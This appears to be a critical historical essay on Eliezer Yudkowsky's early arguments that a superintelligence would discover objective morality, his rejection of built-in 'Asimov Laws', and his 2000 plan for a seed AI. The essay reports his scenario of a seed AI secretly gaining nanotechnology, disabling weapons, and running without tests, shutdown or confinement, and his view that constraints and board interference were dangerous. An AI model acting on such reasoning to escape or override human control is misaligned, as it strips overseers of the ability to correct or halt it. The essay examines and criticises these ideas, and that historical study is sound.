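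He assumed a mind that acts on its goals, each of which has a value and a justification. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so a mind does better if it can check what its goals are for. Nearly all goals are subgoals like these, which a mind wants only because they serve something else. The chain of subgoals usually ends in a supergoal that evolution built in, such as not itching, or in one that we picked up in childhood and never questioned.

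Yudkowsky thought these endings did not count, because nothing justified them. A proper ending would be a goal that justified itself, and he defined the Meaning of Life as such a goal. He compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused cause that some philosophers put at the start of all others. He expected any mind that questioned all its goals to form this idea and look for the Meaning of Life. Until it succeeded, even a Power would have the interim goal that Yudkowsky had adopted for himself, to find it. He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical," because a Power that found the answer would act on it.

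Demanding a justification makes sense for a subgoal, because a subgoal is supposed to be useful for some other goal. A supergoal has no further goal to serve. Someone who dislikes pain for its own sake has not made a logical mistake, even though the dislike evolved. A mind could therefore check all its subgoals carefully and never see a reason to check its supergoal. In the tissue example, the person checks in order to save effort, and that motive comes from the person's other goals.

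It is also unclear whether any goal could justify itself. One critic told Yudkowsky that it was meaningless to call a goal self-justifying, since justification relates two different things, and if anything could justify itself then everything could. Yudkowsky replied on 5 December that the same reasoning would abolish self-reference, although some sentences do refer to themselves and most do not. This is a fair answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but anyone can write a sentence that refers to itself, whereas his example of something self-justifying was the reason anything exists at all, which nobody knows. Sullivan wrote that "the universe exists" and "life lives and breeds," and did not expect an answer to either question.

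Even if some goals need no further goal to justify them, those goals might differ from mind to mind. Yudkowsky reasoned that because the Meaning of Life would depend on nothing else, it would be the same for all observers. But one person's chain of reasons could end in that person's happiness and another's in theirs. He argued that even if the Meaning turned out to be a private experience such as pleasure, its justification would apply to everyone, just as an explanation of consciousness has to cover all minds. That follows only if the goodness of pleasure is a fact about the world, as consciousness is, and Sullivan doubted that it was. When somebody complained on 31 December that Yudkowsky wrote as if there were only one Meaning of Life, he answered that he had already explained himself at length and that repetition would not help.

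The most serious gap in the argument is between finding out what is right and doing it. Sullivan asked how Yudkowsky could assume that a Power would be ethical once it found the Meaning when he did not know what the Meaning was. Yudkowsky had noticed the gap himself, and on 2 December he admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics. He wrote that whether the Meaning would bind a Power depended on how far the Power could redesign itself and on how its "pleasure centers" were situated in its mind. He thought that any Power smart enough to threaten humanity seriously would be bound, "but that's just my professional opinion." A day later he reduced this to half a sentence, which made the Power's ethics depend on whether the Meaning could override its built-in goals, and by the last paragraph of the same post he had dropped the condition.

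On 2 December he also argued that people feared the Powers would regard us as insignificant because of an evolved paranoia about being replaced, and that the Powers had no reason to share this paranoia. That may explain some of the fear, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. Vinge had based his own fear on how humans treat animals, which doesn't depend on paranoia.

### Why built-in laws looked dangerous

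If a Power becomes ethical when the Meaning of Life overrides its built-in goals, then making those goals harder to override makes the Power less likely to be ethical. By this reasoning, a law against harming humans, which most people would regard as a safeguard, could prevent the machine from doing what is right. So when someone suggested on 8 December leaving certain values "inerasably etched on the newborn power," Yudkowsky replied in capitals that this line of thought was the greatest known danger to humanity. He thought nuclear war was not worth mentioning in comparison, and that even "gray goo" (nanomachines that copy themselves out of control) might leave some survivors.

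Yudkowsky also doubted that such laws would hold. In an exchange that continued in *Goal-based AI* (1996), he compared hardwired goals to human emotions, which act by changing how much we value our other goals. People can override their emotions, often in ways that greatly reduce their evolutionary fitness, as when they choose celibacy. If evolution could not make emotions binding, a programmer presumably would not do much better with hardwired goals. Yudkowsky predicted that hardwiring would destabilise the goal system and fail, and that it would be disastrous if it worked. His correspondent, who described himself as an ordinary "grunt programmer", did not claim that his own speculations were any better, but he questioned Yudkowsky's willingness to let such speculation guide dangerous actions. He was right about the burden of proof, which falls on the person who proposes to release a superintelligence.

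By 1998 Yudkowsky had made the rejection of built-in laws part of a design for AI. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished, 210-kilobyte work on how to build a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself until it surpasses humans. The work's table of contents lists sections on "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws".

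Yudkowsky gave the fullest defence of that directive the following February in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), which imagines two AIs that differ in one respect. Bostrom's AI starts with the unexplained goal of maximising joy, while Yudkowsky's has no such goal but reasons that joy is probably good and acts accordingly. Both have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans", which Yudkowsky's AI holds as conclusions with reasons attached and Bostrom's holds as certainties, extra goals or special code. At first they behave almost identically.

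Both AIs then redesign their own goal systems. Yudkowsky's AI can carry its goals over because the reasons for them are spread throughout its knowledge, and if it loses a goal, it can rebuild it from those reasons. Bostrom's AI finds a goal with no reasons to support it. It may decide the goal is left over from bad programming, discard it and assemble new goals from knowledge that nobody prepared for that purpose. Yudkowsky wrote that "Lord knows" what it would do then.

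This argument does not depend on objective morality, and it is better than the one from 1996. A machine that rewrites itself may well lose a rule it does not understand. But reasons persuade only a mind that already cares about what they appeal to. Telling a robot that a child will get hurt if it drops the vase will affect its behaviour only if it cares about children. So a builder who explains a rule to the machine instead of imposing it still has to find some concern that the explanation can appeal to.

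In the same post, Yudkowsky said he had realised that day that an AI of his design did not need a goal system. He had expected one to last well into superintelligence, and said he had been "flat wrong". He took this as proof that he had been wise to design for surprises. It could equally have made him less sure of the 1996 argument, which began from the assumption that minds are built around goals.

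### Survival and the right outcome

Yudkowsky's post of 3 December 1996 addresses human extinction. If our lives had objective meaning, he wrote, the Powers would know it. If our lives had none, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms." He believed that our lives did have meaning, and said that this belief was not all faith but that his other grounds for it were unpublished. Sullivan replied "I care" to the remark about atoms.

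Yudkowsky was therefore confident that the outcome would be moral, but he expected humans to survive only because he also believed that they mattered. His reasoning about goals did not support that belief. A self-justifying goal that we know nothing about might require preserving humanity, or it might have nothing to do with us.

Bostrom pressed Yudkowsky on this in March 1999. Yudkowsky had said that he did not intend to let humanity be wiped out by selfish, badly programmed machines that were less than human. Bostrom didn't want to be wiped out by greater-than-human beings either, and asked whether Yudkowsky would say the same of them. Yudkowsky would not, and wrote that he was content "to let transhumans make their own judgements." He would actively oppose any attempt to destroy humanity, but he thought a mind intelligent enough to do it without risking a horrible mistake ought to be able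 to succeed in spite of him. This leaves out the possibility that a mind could be strong enough to defeat him and still be mistaken, or never have considered whether it was right.

Yudkowsky showed the same attitude when he quoted Vinge. He begins *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000) by saying that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors." He then quotes Vinge's lines about the end of the human era, which Vinge wrote as a warning, and uses them to introduce good news: the runaway improvement of minds, which he calls the really interesting part. The danger he mentions in this opening is that we might blow ourselves to dust first.

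### Worlds without meaning

Yudkowsky's other main argument came from decision theory. He stated it on the list on 3 December 1998, after Alejandro Dubrovsky asked what chain of logic had led him to seek the Singularity. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he attributes the argument to "Eliezer1997", but warns that he is reassembling old ideas with a modern mind and does not trust the result.

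Yudkowsky (1998) began his argument without assuming that any goal has value. Either at least one goal has value or none does. If none does, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot affect what anyone should do. We can therefore act as if some goal has value, even though we do not know which. He also called it very probable that a superintelligence is the best way to discover the unknown values, and that it will try to get them right and act on them. He concluded that creating a superintelligence is a worthwhile goal.

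The cancelling step is valid as mathematics. Let *u* be the chance that something has value, *V* the value of an action if so, and *c* the value that every action shares if not. The expected value of the action is *uV* + (1 − *u*)*c*. The last term is the same for every action, so the choice depends only on *V*, however small *u* is, as long as it is not zero. Yudkowsky had set *c* to zero because, as he explains in 2008, he thought of utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain. But the term would also cancel if *c* were 100, or any other value that was the same for every action.

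Without objective morality, choices are equal only if nothing matters to anybody. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that people would still have goals that only they valued. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, it might value the result and he might not, and with subjective values they could both be correct. Worlds without objective morality therefore do not cancel out, because they still contain very specific things that he should do, and opposing the AI might be one of them.

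Yudkowsky had tried to deal with such worlds in 1998. He assumed that moral questions have unique answers, independent of any observer and perhaps as strange as quantum physics. If this was false, he argued, he could do whatever he wanted without being wrong, and he wanted to behave as if it was true. This may have permitted his own behaviour, but in such a world people who wanted to go on living would be just as free to stop him. Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich the same day, saying that his old account was out of date. He had separated the interim goal from objective morality, and the AI now needed to assume only that one option was "most correct", to which Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This explains how the AI would make choices, but it gives Fabulich no reason to want it built, because the option most correct to the AI might be to use his body as raw material.

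Yudkowsky also believed he could answer anyone who predicted that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. As he recalls it, he thought they had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right, which there seemed to be no reason to believe, or that nothing was right, in which case building a superintelligence could not be wrong. But they could also believe that wiping out humanity would be wrong and that the machine would do it anyway.

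### An illustration with numbers

Some invented figures make the effect of these assumptions easier to see. Here *p* is the chance that objective morality exists, a good outcome scores +100, a bad one scores −100, and not building a superintelligence scores 0. The starting assumption is that a superintelligence always does what is right if there is such a thing. If worlds without objective morality count as 0, building one scores 100*p*, which is positive for any *p* above zero.

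If people's survival also counts in those worlds, and the superintelligence destroys people there, building it scores 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.5.

Finally, let *q* be the chance that a mind that discovers what is right is motivated by it, and suppose the outcome is bad if the mind is not motivated. A good outcome now requires both that morality exists and that it motivates the machine. The chance of this is *pq*, so building the machine scores 200*pq* − 100.

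| Chance that objective morality exists (*p*) | Worlds without it count as 0 | Survival counts there too | Survival counts, and *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | −98 | −99 |
| 0.3 | 30 | −40 | −70 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

On these figures, someone who is 90 per cent sure that objective morality exists, but thinks it an even chance that the machine would care about it, should not build the machine. Even with Yudkowsky's cancelling step, which counts worlds without morality as 0, building scores 100*p*(2*q* − 1), which is negative for every *p* when *q* is below 0.5. The step protects his conclusion from doubts about whether morality exists, but not from doubts about whether the machine would care about it.

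The figures may overstate the harm from a machine indifferent to morality, which might leave people alone. Yudkowsky would have scored not building well below zero, because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology would arrive first. If not building scores −50, building is the better choice even at −10, so the argument depends on how bad not building would be.

### Bostrom's objections

Nick Bostrom debated the subject with Yudkowsky for about ten days in February and March 1999. Bostrom first argued that a being does not want to change its fundamental values or look for a way around them, just as people don't try to abolish their survival instinct merely because it evolved. Yudkowsky answered that he *was* trying to abolish his, since a product of evolution was unlikely to match the right thing to do. He argued that we don't know morality is arbitrary, and that some things, such as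 joy, are more likely to be good than others, such as pain. He said choice depends on differences in desirability, as a heat engine depends on differences in temperature. In his view, any mind that was not certain that all goals are equally valid would find such differences and form its own goals from them, whatever goals it started with.

He called this a formal result, and Yudkowsky sketched it the next day. The AI starts without having been given any goals and reasons, as in the cancelling argument, that it can act as if some unknown goal has value. It also knows that thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, so it acquires the goal of thinking about the unknown goal.

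But the slate is not blank, because a machine with no goals has no reason to choose the option with the higher expected value, and programmers who make it choose that way have given it a goal. A machine that already has a goal raises a different difficulty, because uncertainty about what is good affects its choices only if it wants to do good. Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that makes park benches could agree that joy is probably good and find this irrelevant to making park benches.

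Bostrom then suggested starting superintelligences off with respect for human rights, which could do no harm if they would discover objective morality and change their values to fit it. He was willing to let them alter their own motives later, once they understood what they were doing, and wanted firm restraints only for early machines, such as a cleaning robot that stops when it hears a cry of distress. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as the rational outcome of the debate, but would rather produce the same behaviour through what the AI knew. He worried that an AI with imposed goals might go insane when those goals conflicted with the ones it had reasoned out.

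His claims were hard to reconcile. If a superintelligence reaches the right values from any starting point, a built-in law to respect human rights should do it little harm. But if such a law can drive it insane, the starting point matters, and a good outcome depends on good engineering.

On 25 February Bostrom made two objections to the expected-utility argument. He argued that if we know nothing about objective values, the search for them might itself have "horribly negative utility", so Yudkowsky needed some knowledge of what was good before he could recommend anything. He also argued that a rational agent acts on its present preferences, so someone who doesn't want to discover objective values can rationally ignore them. The first objection is hard to answer. Yudkowsky had insisted in 1998 that neither he nor anyone else knew what the objective morality was, but his remark about joy and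 pain shows that he relied on some human guesses about it.

Yudkowsky replied that evening by setting objective morality aside. An AI could make choices without any initial goals, he wrote, and superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all. An AI's moral beliefs would depend on how it reasoned and what it knew. It might believe in objective morality, subjective morality or self-preservation, or whatever its programmers told it. He was defending his architecture, but he conceded much of the original claim, since a mind that could come to believe any of these is not bound to find the one true ethics. Bostrom thought the denial of goals was a confusion about words, because intelligent behaviour is purposeful and so needs a purpose. A cold military commander may have no emotions, but he still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

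They also disagreed about whether people ever reason their way to new fundamental values. Yudkowsky said that his own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom thought the last of these was nearly empty. Yudkowsky answered that it had real content for him, because he would give up the Singularity if he thought it was wrong. He also cited a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic. Bostrom replied that belief in the healing power of crystals is a mistake about facts, and that correcting it changes no values. The two men may have been describing the same thing, since someone who has always wanted to do right can change every plan as they learn more. But Yudkowsky's machine would still have to get that wish from somewhere.

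### What a moral realist could reply

Yudkowsky later found that he had misunderstood the word "should". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he writes that he had pictured it as a pure essence of compellingness that would bind any mind that derived a "should". He had then assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is what people mean by "right".

What would compel every mind could easily differ from what is right. If an argument made every mind that understood it spend the rest of its existence counting prime numbers, nobody would call the counting right. It may also be true that torture is wrong and that some minds could understand this perfectly and not care.

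A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anybody believes, has a good reply, which is that minds respond to some reasons without needing a desire to do so. Someone who follows a valid proof accepts the theorem, and we would doubt the intelligence of a mind that followed every step and did not. If there are also truths about what we have reason to *do*, then ignoring them is a failure of reasoning too, and a mind that reasons superbly about everything else is unlikely to fail here. The realist can add that nobody knows how to write out a complicated final goal in full, so a superintelligence would have to work out what its goals mean, and in doing so it would be reasoning about what to value.

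This is the best case for Yudkowsky's early view, and the objection that an "ought" never follows from pure logic does not refute it. He recalls answering that the same reasoning would show that nothing exists, since every real thing seems to come from another real thing. He therefore classed morality with existence and consciousness as a problem too hard for humans, and took its difficulty as another reason to build a superintelligence. His 1996 comparison with the First Cause suggests that he remembered this correctly. But if he could not solve the problem, he also could not know that a machine would act on the solution.

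The realist's reply has a similar limit. A mind that ignores moral reasons could still predict, plan and design better machines than itself, which is all that Vinge's runaway requires, even if the realist is right not to call it "intelligent". Its builders would need to know whether their particular program responded to moral reasons, and they could not learn that from a theory about ideal reasoners. The orthogonality thesis, the later claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is about programs of this kind.

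On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky still expected that enough superintelligence would reach the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with," and he wrote that he would not dream of doing anything irrevocable without it. But in the next paragraph he allowed that other people had to weigh the possibility that even late Powers, or superintelligences, would be sensitive to their initial conditions. Vinge had placed his hopes in those conditions in 1993. By September 2000 Yudkowsky thought programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if life turned out to have no meaning.

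## The plan to outrace nanotechnology and the founding of the Singularity Institute, 1999 to 2000

The early singularitarians feared that humanity would soon die out, but Yudkowsky, who wrote their strategy, expected the danger to come from nanotechnology and AI to prevent it. He announced the strategy on the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, with 2010 as its target date. He had decided to write it in April 1999, when he saw how a new programming language might lead step by step to a superintelligence.

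*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined success as the existence of at least one "transhuman", a mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. Failure was any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, leaving nobody to create such a mind. Yudkowsky added that most people would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so a war that killed billions would probably count as at least a partial failure.

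A superintelligence that killed everyone would not meet this definition of failure, since it would itself be intelligent life. It might even meet the definition of success. Yudkowsky would presumably have called the result a partial failure because of the deaths, but he wrote his criteria with weapons in mind, and they do not distinguish an AI that protects people from one that replaces them.

### The nanotechnology deadline

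Yudkowsky feared the kind of technology Drexler had described, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought an accident with such machines was much less likely, and less deadly, than "nanowar", their deliberate use by armed forces. He pictured powerful organisations developing the weapons as fast as they could, keeping everyone else away from them and using them at once for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties, and saw a significant chance that nobody would survive. He believed that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that had helped prevent nuclear war, and that nanoweapons would lack them.

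He also admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos in detail. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, what it could do at each stage or how long the software would take to write. This matters because the whole schedule depended on the deadline. If designing useful nanomachines is slow work, the dangerous abilities arrive one at a time and governments have years to react. The year 2010 passed without any such machines.

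To find his deadlines, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first.

| Technology | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier, as an even chance |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| First contributions from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
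| Uploading (copying a mind into a computer) | 2040 |

By these figures, AI would arrive ten years too late, so someone had to speed up its development. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005, which he increasingly thought might be the real deadline. He thought the plan was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading had much further to go, and he thought its technologies were considerably harder to speed up.

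That is a reasonable case against waiting for uploading, but a weaker one against other ways of improving human minds. He himself estimated that the re-engineered adults would arrive five years before AI and the headbands at the same time as AI, so AI would come first only if money and effort sped it up much more than the alternatives. Vinge, by contrast, had argued in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than creating AI.

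Vinge also cared about which route people took to the Singularity, but Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as a baby human or a baby AI. Even if minds of human origin were nicer, he argued, supporters of the human route would be foolish to sabotage AI research, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. This is a sound argument against sabotage, but it does not help a donor choose which route to fund.

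### From a programming language to the final run

Yudkowsky planned backwards from the seed AI. He thought a mind was too complicated for any single project with a realistic budget to write, so he wanted volunteers around the world to develop the basic architecture as open-source software, as they had developed the Linux operating system. One part, Flare, would be a programming language in which people and programs could easily attach notes to any piece of code. The other, Aicore, would be a framework for AI, made of modules that each handled one subject, such as cash flow or the source code of programs. Neither existed yet. Yudkowsky had over half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for describing it so early. He modelled Aicore on Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from playing games to designing circuits.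 Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the only real attempt anyone had made to build a whole artificial mind.

An industry would then grow around the free software. Yudkowsky planned to offer companies a tool that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. He did not want to promise them a replacement for human experts, which he called a minefield for AI. Companies would pay for improvements out of self-interest, and copies of the AI would share what they learned through a worldwide pool. Eventually the copies could translate any program, including their own code, into any other language and make it run faster. He called this stage the "self-optimizing compiler", an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen.

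The third step was the seed AI, which Yudkowsky named Elisson. Its programmers would take the best version of Aicore, remove the shortcuts and explain every part of its design to it, from the lowest level of code to the reasoning behind the architecture. They would give it the goal of "better thinking", by which he meant getting better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality. He wrote that every earlier stage existed only to build support for this one.

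If Elisson showed flashes of real creativity and then reached the limits of its hardware, the Institute would begin the final run, which Yudkowsky called the "Last Program". If its own machines weren't good enough, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. If no available computer was good enough, the researchers would keep working and try again with a better one. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass through the human level quickly. If it got stuck there, he wrote, "we'll probably have to grit our teeth", tell the public and hope for the best.

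Once past that level, the machine would take charge. In the plan's statement of purpose, Yudkowsky had described a seed AI that improves itself until "it can decide what to do next". He wanted the Institute to keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement, because a new mind might attract attention if it tried to rent one. He thought a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins might be enough, though he said he was no expert. Within a few days the AI would have full nanotechnology. Its tiny machines would spread and multiply in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, which would keep "the newborn Mind safe from humanity" and stop people from harming one another. He also expected the 150,000 deaths a day to end.

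The rescue therefore relied on nanotechnology, the same technology that Yudkowsky expected to destroy the world. A single machine would acquire it in secret, within days. He feared nanotechnology because of what people would do with it, and he assumed the machine would not do the same.

He thought Flare might be ready for release in six months to a year, and that Aicore might do something impressive two or three years after he handed Flare to somebody else. He did not expect many users within four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years for everything else. He guessed that the work could start with about $100,000, but that an organisation with a real chance of beating the deadline would need between $100 million and $1 billion.

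### What would make the machine safe

Yudkowsky did plan some precautions. He thought that once AIs around the world were exchanging improvements, a runaway might start before anyone intended it. He therefore wanted the second major version of Aicore to include his interim goal of finding the meaning of life, and the third to have a safe and fairly complete goal system with "almost all the precautions we'd want in a real AI". He did not list these precautions in the body of the plan, but in 1999 his examples had included "Don't harm humans". So he thought programmers had to get the goal system right, even though he expected a superintelligence to work out the right values for itself.

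His account of the last stages is much thinner. Yudkowsky described no test of Elisson's goals before the final run, no way to stop it and no attempt to keep it away from the outside world. He did not justify leaving out confinement there by arguing, as Vinge had, that it would fail. Even someone who believed that would have no reason to give the AI a nanotechnology laboratory.

He worried that people might interfere with the final run. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready and the Institute's board consists of donors who thought the Singularity sounded cool. They lose their nerve, or they start meddling with the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He thought a mature leadership would have to take some risks, including leaving the seed AI alone.

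Yudkowsky wanted the person who knew most about the AI to decide how to program it. "Well, me, of course," he wrote, before adding that he hoped to find a replacement. He thought it was enough that such a person, even one who might not share his philosophy, would be "unlikely to voluntarily do anything blatantly suicidal." But an engineer who misjudges what a machine will do can destroy everyone without meaning to, and the person who knows the code best may still not know it well enough.

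He conceded that engineers might make mistakes, but thought it would be worse to make the question political, because governments and television commentators would then claim a say too. To protect the engineers, he proposed that the Institute publish its code, accounts and salaries, so that if the board tried to spoil the project, staff could leave together, take everything with them and start again elsewhere. He expected to sit on the board himself, so he was limiting his own power too. But these arrangements only made the project harder to stop, and gave nobody outside the engineering team a way to halt a run that looked dangerous.

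### Opponents, and a second chance

Yudkowsky expected opposition from the public and perhaps from the government. He thought the United States was unlikely to ban AI research completely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he wanted to be ready for a ban. He thought the project should keep copies of its work in several countries and be prepared to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If that failed, it could go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He had once planned to run the Last Program on computers all over the Internet, but he dropped the idea mainly because it would have been such a tempting target for regulation and protest.

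He preferred to keep the Singularity from the general public for as long as possible, but doubted this would work. He wanted articles for newcomers to leave out the more shocking details, which interested readers would find on the Web. He forbade outright lies and wanted nobody who went on to read the full story to feel deceived. He also saw no point in toning down the advanced pages, because opponents would accuse the singularitarians of "plotting to bring about the end of humanity" whatever they admitted.

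If nanotechnology came first anyway, the first priority would be to get some people into self-sufficient space stations, beyond the reach of the weapons. He reasoned that as long as intelligent life survived somewhere in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI. He also considered storing knowledge about AI where it would survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia.

Yudkowsky thought the best preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced fast enough computers. Like Deep Blue, it would make up for its lack of insight by searching through enormous numbers of possibilities. He left open whether it could reach human intelligence and did not discuss what goals it would have. Its designers would probably understand it less well than they would understand Elisson, and they would have to switch it on during an emergency.

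### Making inevitability a reason to hurry

Vinge had argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, since any group that held back would lose to one that did not. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning about nanotechnology. In September 1999 somebody on the list called conscious AI one of the biggest liabilities and proposed that transhumanists watch AI research with extra care and curb it if necessary. *Principle of Nonsuppression* (Yudkowsky, 1999) replied that rival groups might sabotage one another until nanomachines or "insane Powers" ate them all. It also warned that suppression could mean that Iraq, rather than the United States, would get nanotechnology. Suppression could also force the AI project to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction", although the plan Yudkowsky published four months later itself ended with a secret run.

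On the first day of 2000, Yudkowsky set out nine principles, including nonsuppression, in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). It defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. An earlier definition of the word required only advocating the idea that a singularity would happen, but Yudkowsky insisted on action. He distinguished a natural event that people bring about from a destiny that arrives whatever they do. He also required singularitarians to want the Singularity for everyone, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave the rest of humanity behind.

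He wanted to hurry because "sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence." In his view, people could choose only which came first, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He argued that if humanity lasted another thousand years, somebody would improve a human brain or build an AI despite any safeguards.

Vinge thought that the Singularity would happen if it was possible at all, whereas Yudkowsky thought that a war could prevent it for good by killing everyone first. That possibility gave singularitarians much more reason to work for the Singularity than if it were coming anyway, and it meant they had to bring it about before the weapons were built. They were not racing other builders of AI, because Yudkowsky held that one singularitarian's success counted as every other's. Vinge had worried that careful builders would lose to careless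 ones, but this mattered little to someone who trusted whatever mind resulted.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons against delay. Delay would not change humanity's basic options, it would condemn people already alive to die of old age, and the force needed to impose it would drive research into the hands of rogue states and terrorists. The second and third reasons matter whatever one believes about AI. The first assumes that nobody could use the extra time to make a good outcome more likely, for instance by learning how to give a machine the right goals.

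This assumption affected Yudkowsky's own method, which was to list the possible futures, estimate how likely each action made them, and choose the action with the highest expected value. His example, which treats the Singularity as a single outcome with a single value, compares two actions. The first has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For the second, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If all other futures count as zero, the first action is better only if the Singularity is more than twice as good as nanowar is bad.

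Suppose instead that AI can go well or badly. Let *a* be the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology, *g* the chance that people survive if it does, and *s* the chance that they survive if nanotechnology comes first. The overall chance of survival is *ag* + (1 − *a*)*s*. The figures below are invented, with *s* set at 0.4.

| Approach | AI comes first (*a*) | People survive the AI (*g*) | Overall chance of survival |
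|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, and any superintelligence is good | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Fast, and any superintelligence is good | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Slow, and care affects the result | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Fast, and care affects the result | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Speed can only help if every superintelligence is good, but if haste makes a bad one more likely, it can kill more people than it saves. Even then, speed can be the better choice if nanotechnology is deadly enough. With *s* at 0.1, the fast approach in the last row gives 0.38, against 0.34 for the slow one. The race argument could therefore hold despite some doubt about AI, provided that almost nobody would survive a nanowar. Yudkowsky thought the danger of total extinction was significant but never called it certain, and his plans for space stations assumed that some people might escape.

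Other transhumanists saw the race the other way round, and Yudkowsky knew it. He mentioned arguments that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that a superhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. He used this disagreement to recommend a truce. Since each side believed that the other's favourite technology would destroy the world, both would do better to leave each other alone. He did not ask in that passage whether the people who feared AI might be right.

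Elsewhere in the *Principles* he did consider that a superintelligence might kill everyone, breaking people up for their atoms because human life had no meaning under the goals that superintelligences come to serve. In that case, he wrote, perhaps "the superintelligences are right and we are wrong". He thought that even if people were certain of this outcome, creating something better might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, and a less pointless way to die than old age or nanowar. The surviving text includes revisions from April 2001, so some of its wording may be later than the plan, but the attitude matches what he had told Bostrom in March 1999.

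### The Institute

Yudkowsky wrote the plan for a Singularity Institute but did not want to be its founder. He thought running a foundation took charisma and organising talent, which were not his strengths, and he saw his job as working on the AI. He ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the architecture private, and because the aim was "the end of the human condition", with any profit a pleasant side effect. He proposed that the Institute be a charity and raise money mainly by finding at least one donor rich enough that it would not have to worry about funding.

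Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute in July 2000. Brian Atkins provided its first funding, as Yudkowsky recalled in a later blog post, *That Tiny Note of Discord*. The organisation is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Much of the plan was soon out of date. In a note added after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute did not then intend to develop its software as open source, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He said he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

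The change affected safety, though Yudkowsky did not give this as a reason for it. Under the open-source plan, strangers could have taken the nearly finished code and carried out the last steps themselves. One of his rules for thinking about the future was to assume that at least one person in any large group will do the thing you are worried about. A private team reduces that risk but gives up some of the outside error-checking he had defended in September 1999.

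The Institute's first purpose was therefore to build a seed AI and use it to bring about the Singularity. Before the founding, Yudkowsky had given it three main tasks: to pay for a prototype, support the volunteers and fund the final project. The first and last remained after the strategy changed. But he wrote both the plan and the note in his own name, so they are evidence of what the Institute meant to do, not a formal statement of its mission.

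They also leave open whether the Institute ever officially held that a superintelligence would be moral by default. Yudkowsky came to it with something close to that belief. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, in 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all. He concluded that nobody on Earth could have a justified conflict of interest over the project. But this was one founder's private reasoning, and Atkins or other supporters could have given money for different reasons.

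But the Institute soon published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring," and described the design that a benevolent one would need. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, which he published as an individual, he still called it "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness or love to people. When a critic claimed that the Singularity would raise up a technical elite and most likely wipe out everybody else, Yudkowsky answered in January 2002 that the Institute's literature contradicted the claim.

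If default morality was ever the Institute's official position, it did not last long. By September 2000, two months after the founding, Yudkowsky was discussing what goals programmers should give an AI in case life had no meaning. The publications of 2001 and 2002 came after that change, so they cannot show what the founders agreed in July.

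## From a fallback goal to Friendly AI, 2000 to 2001

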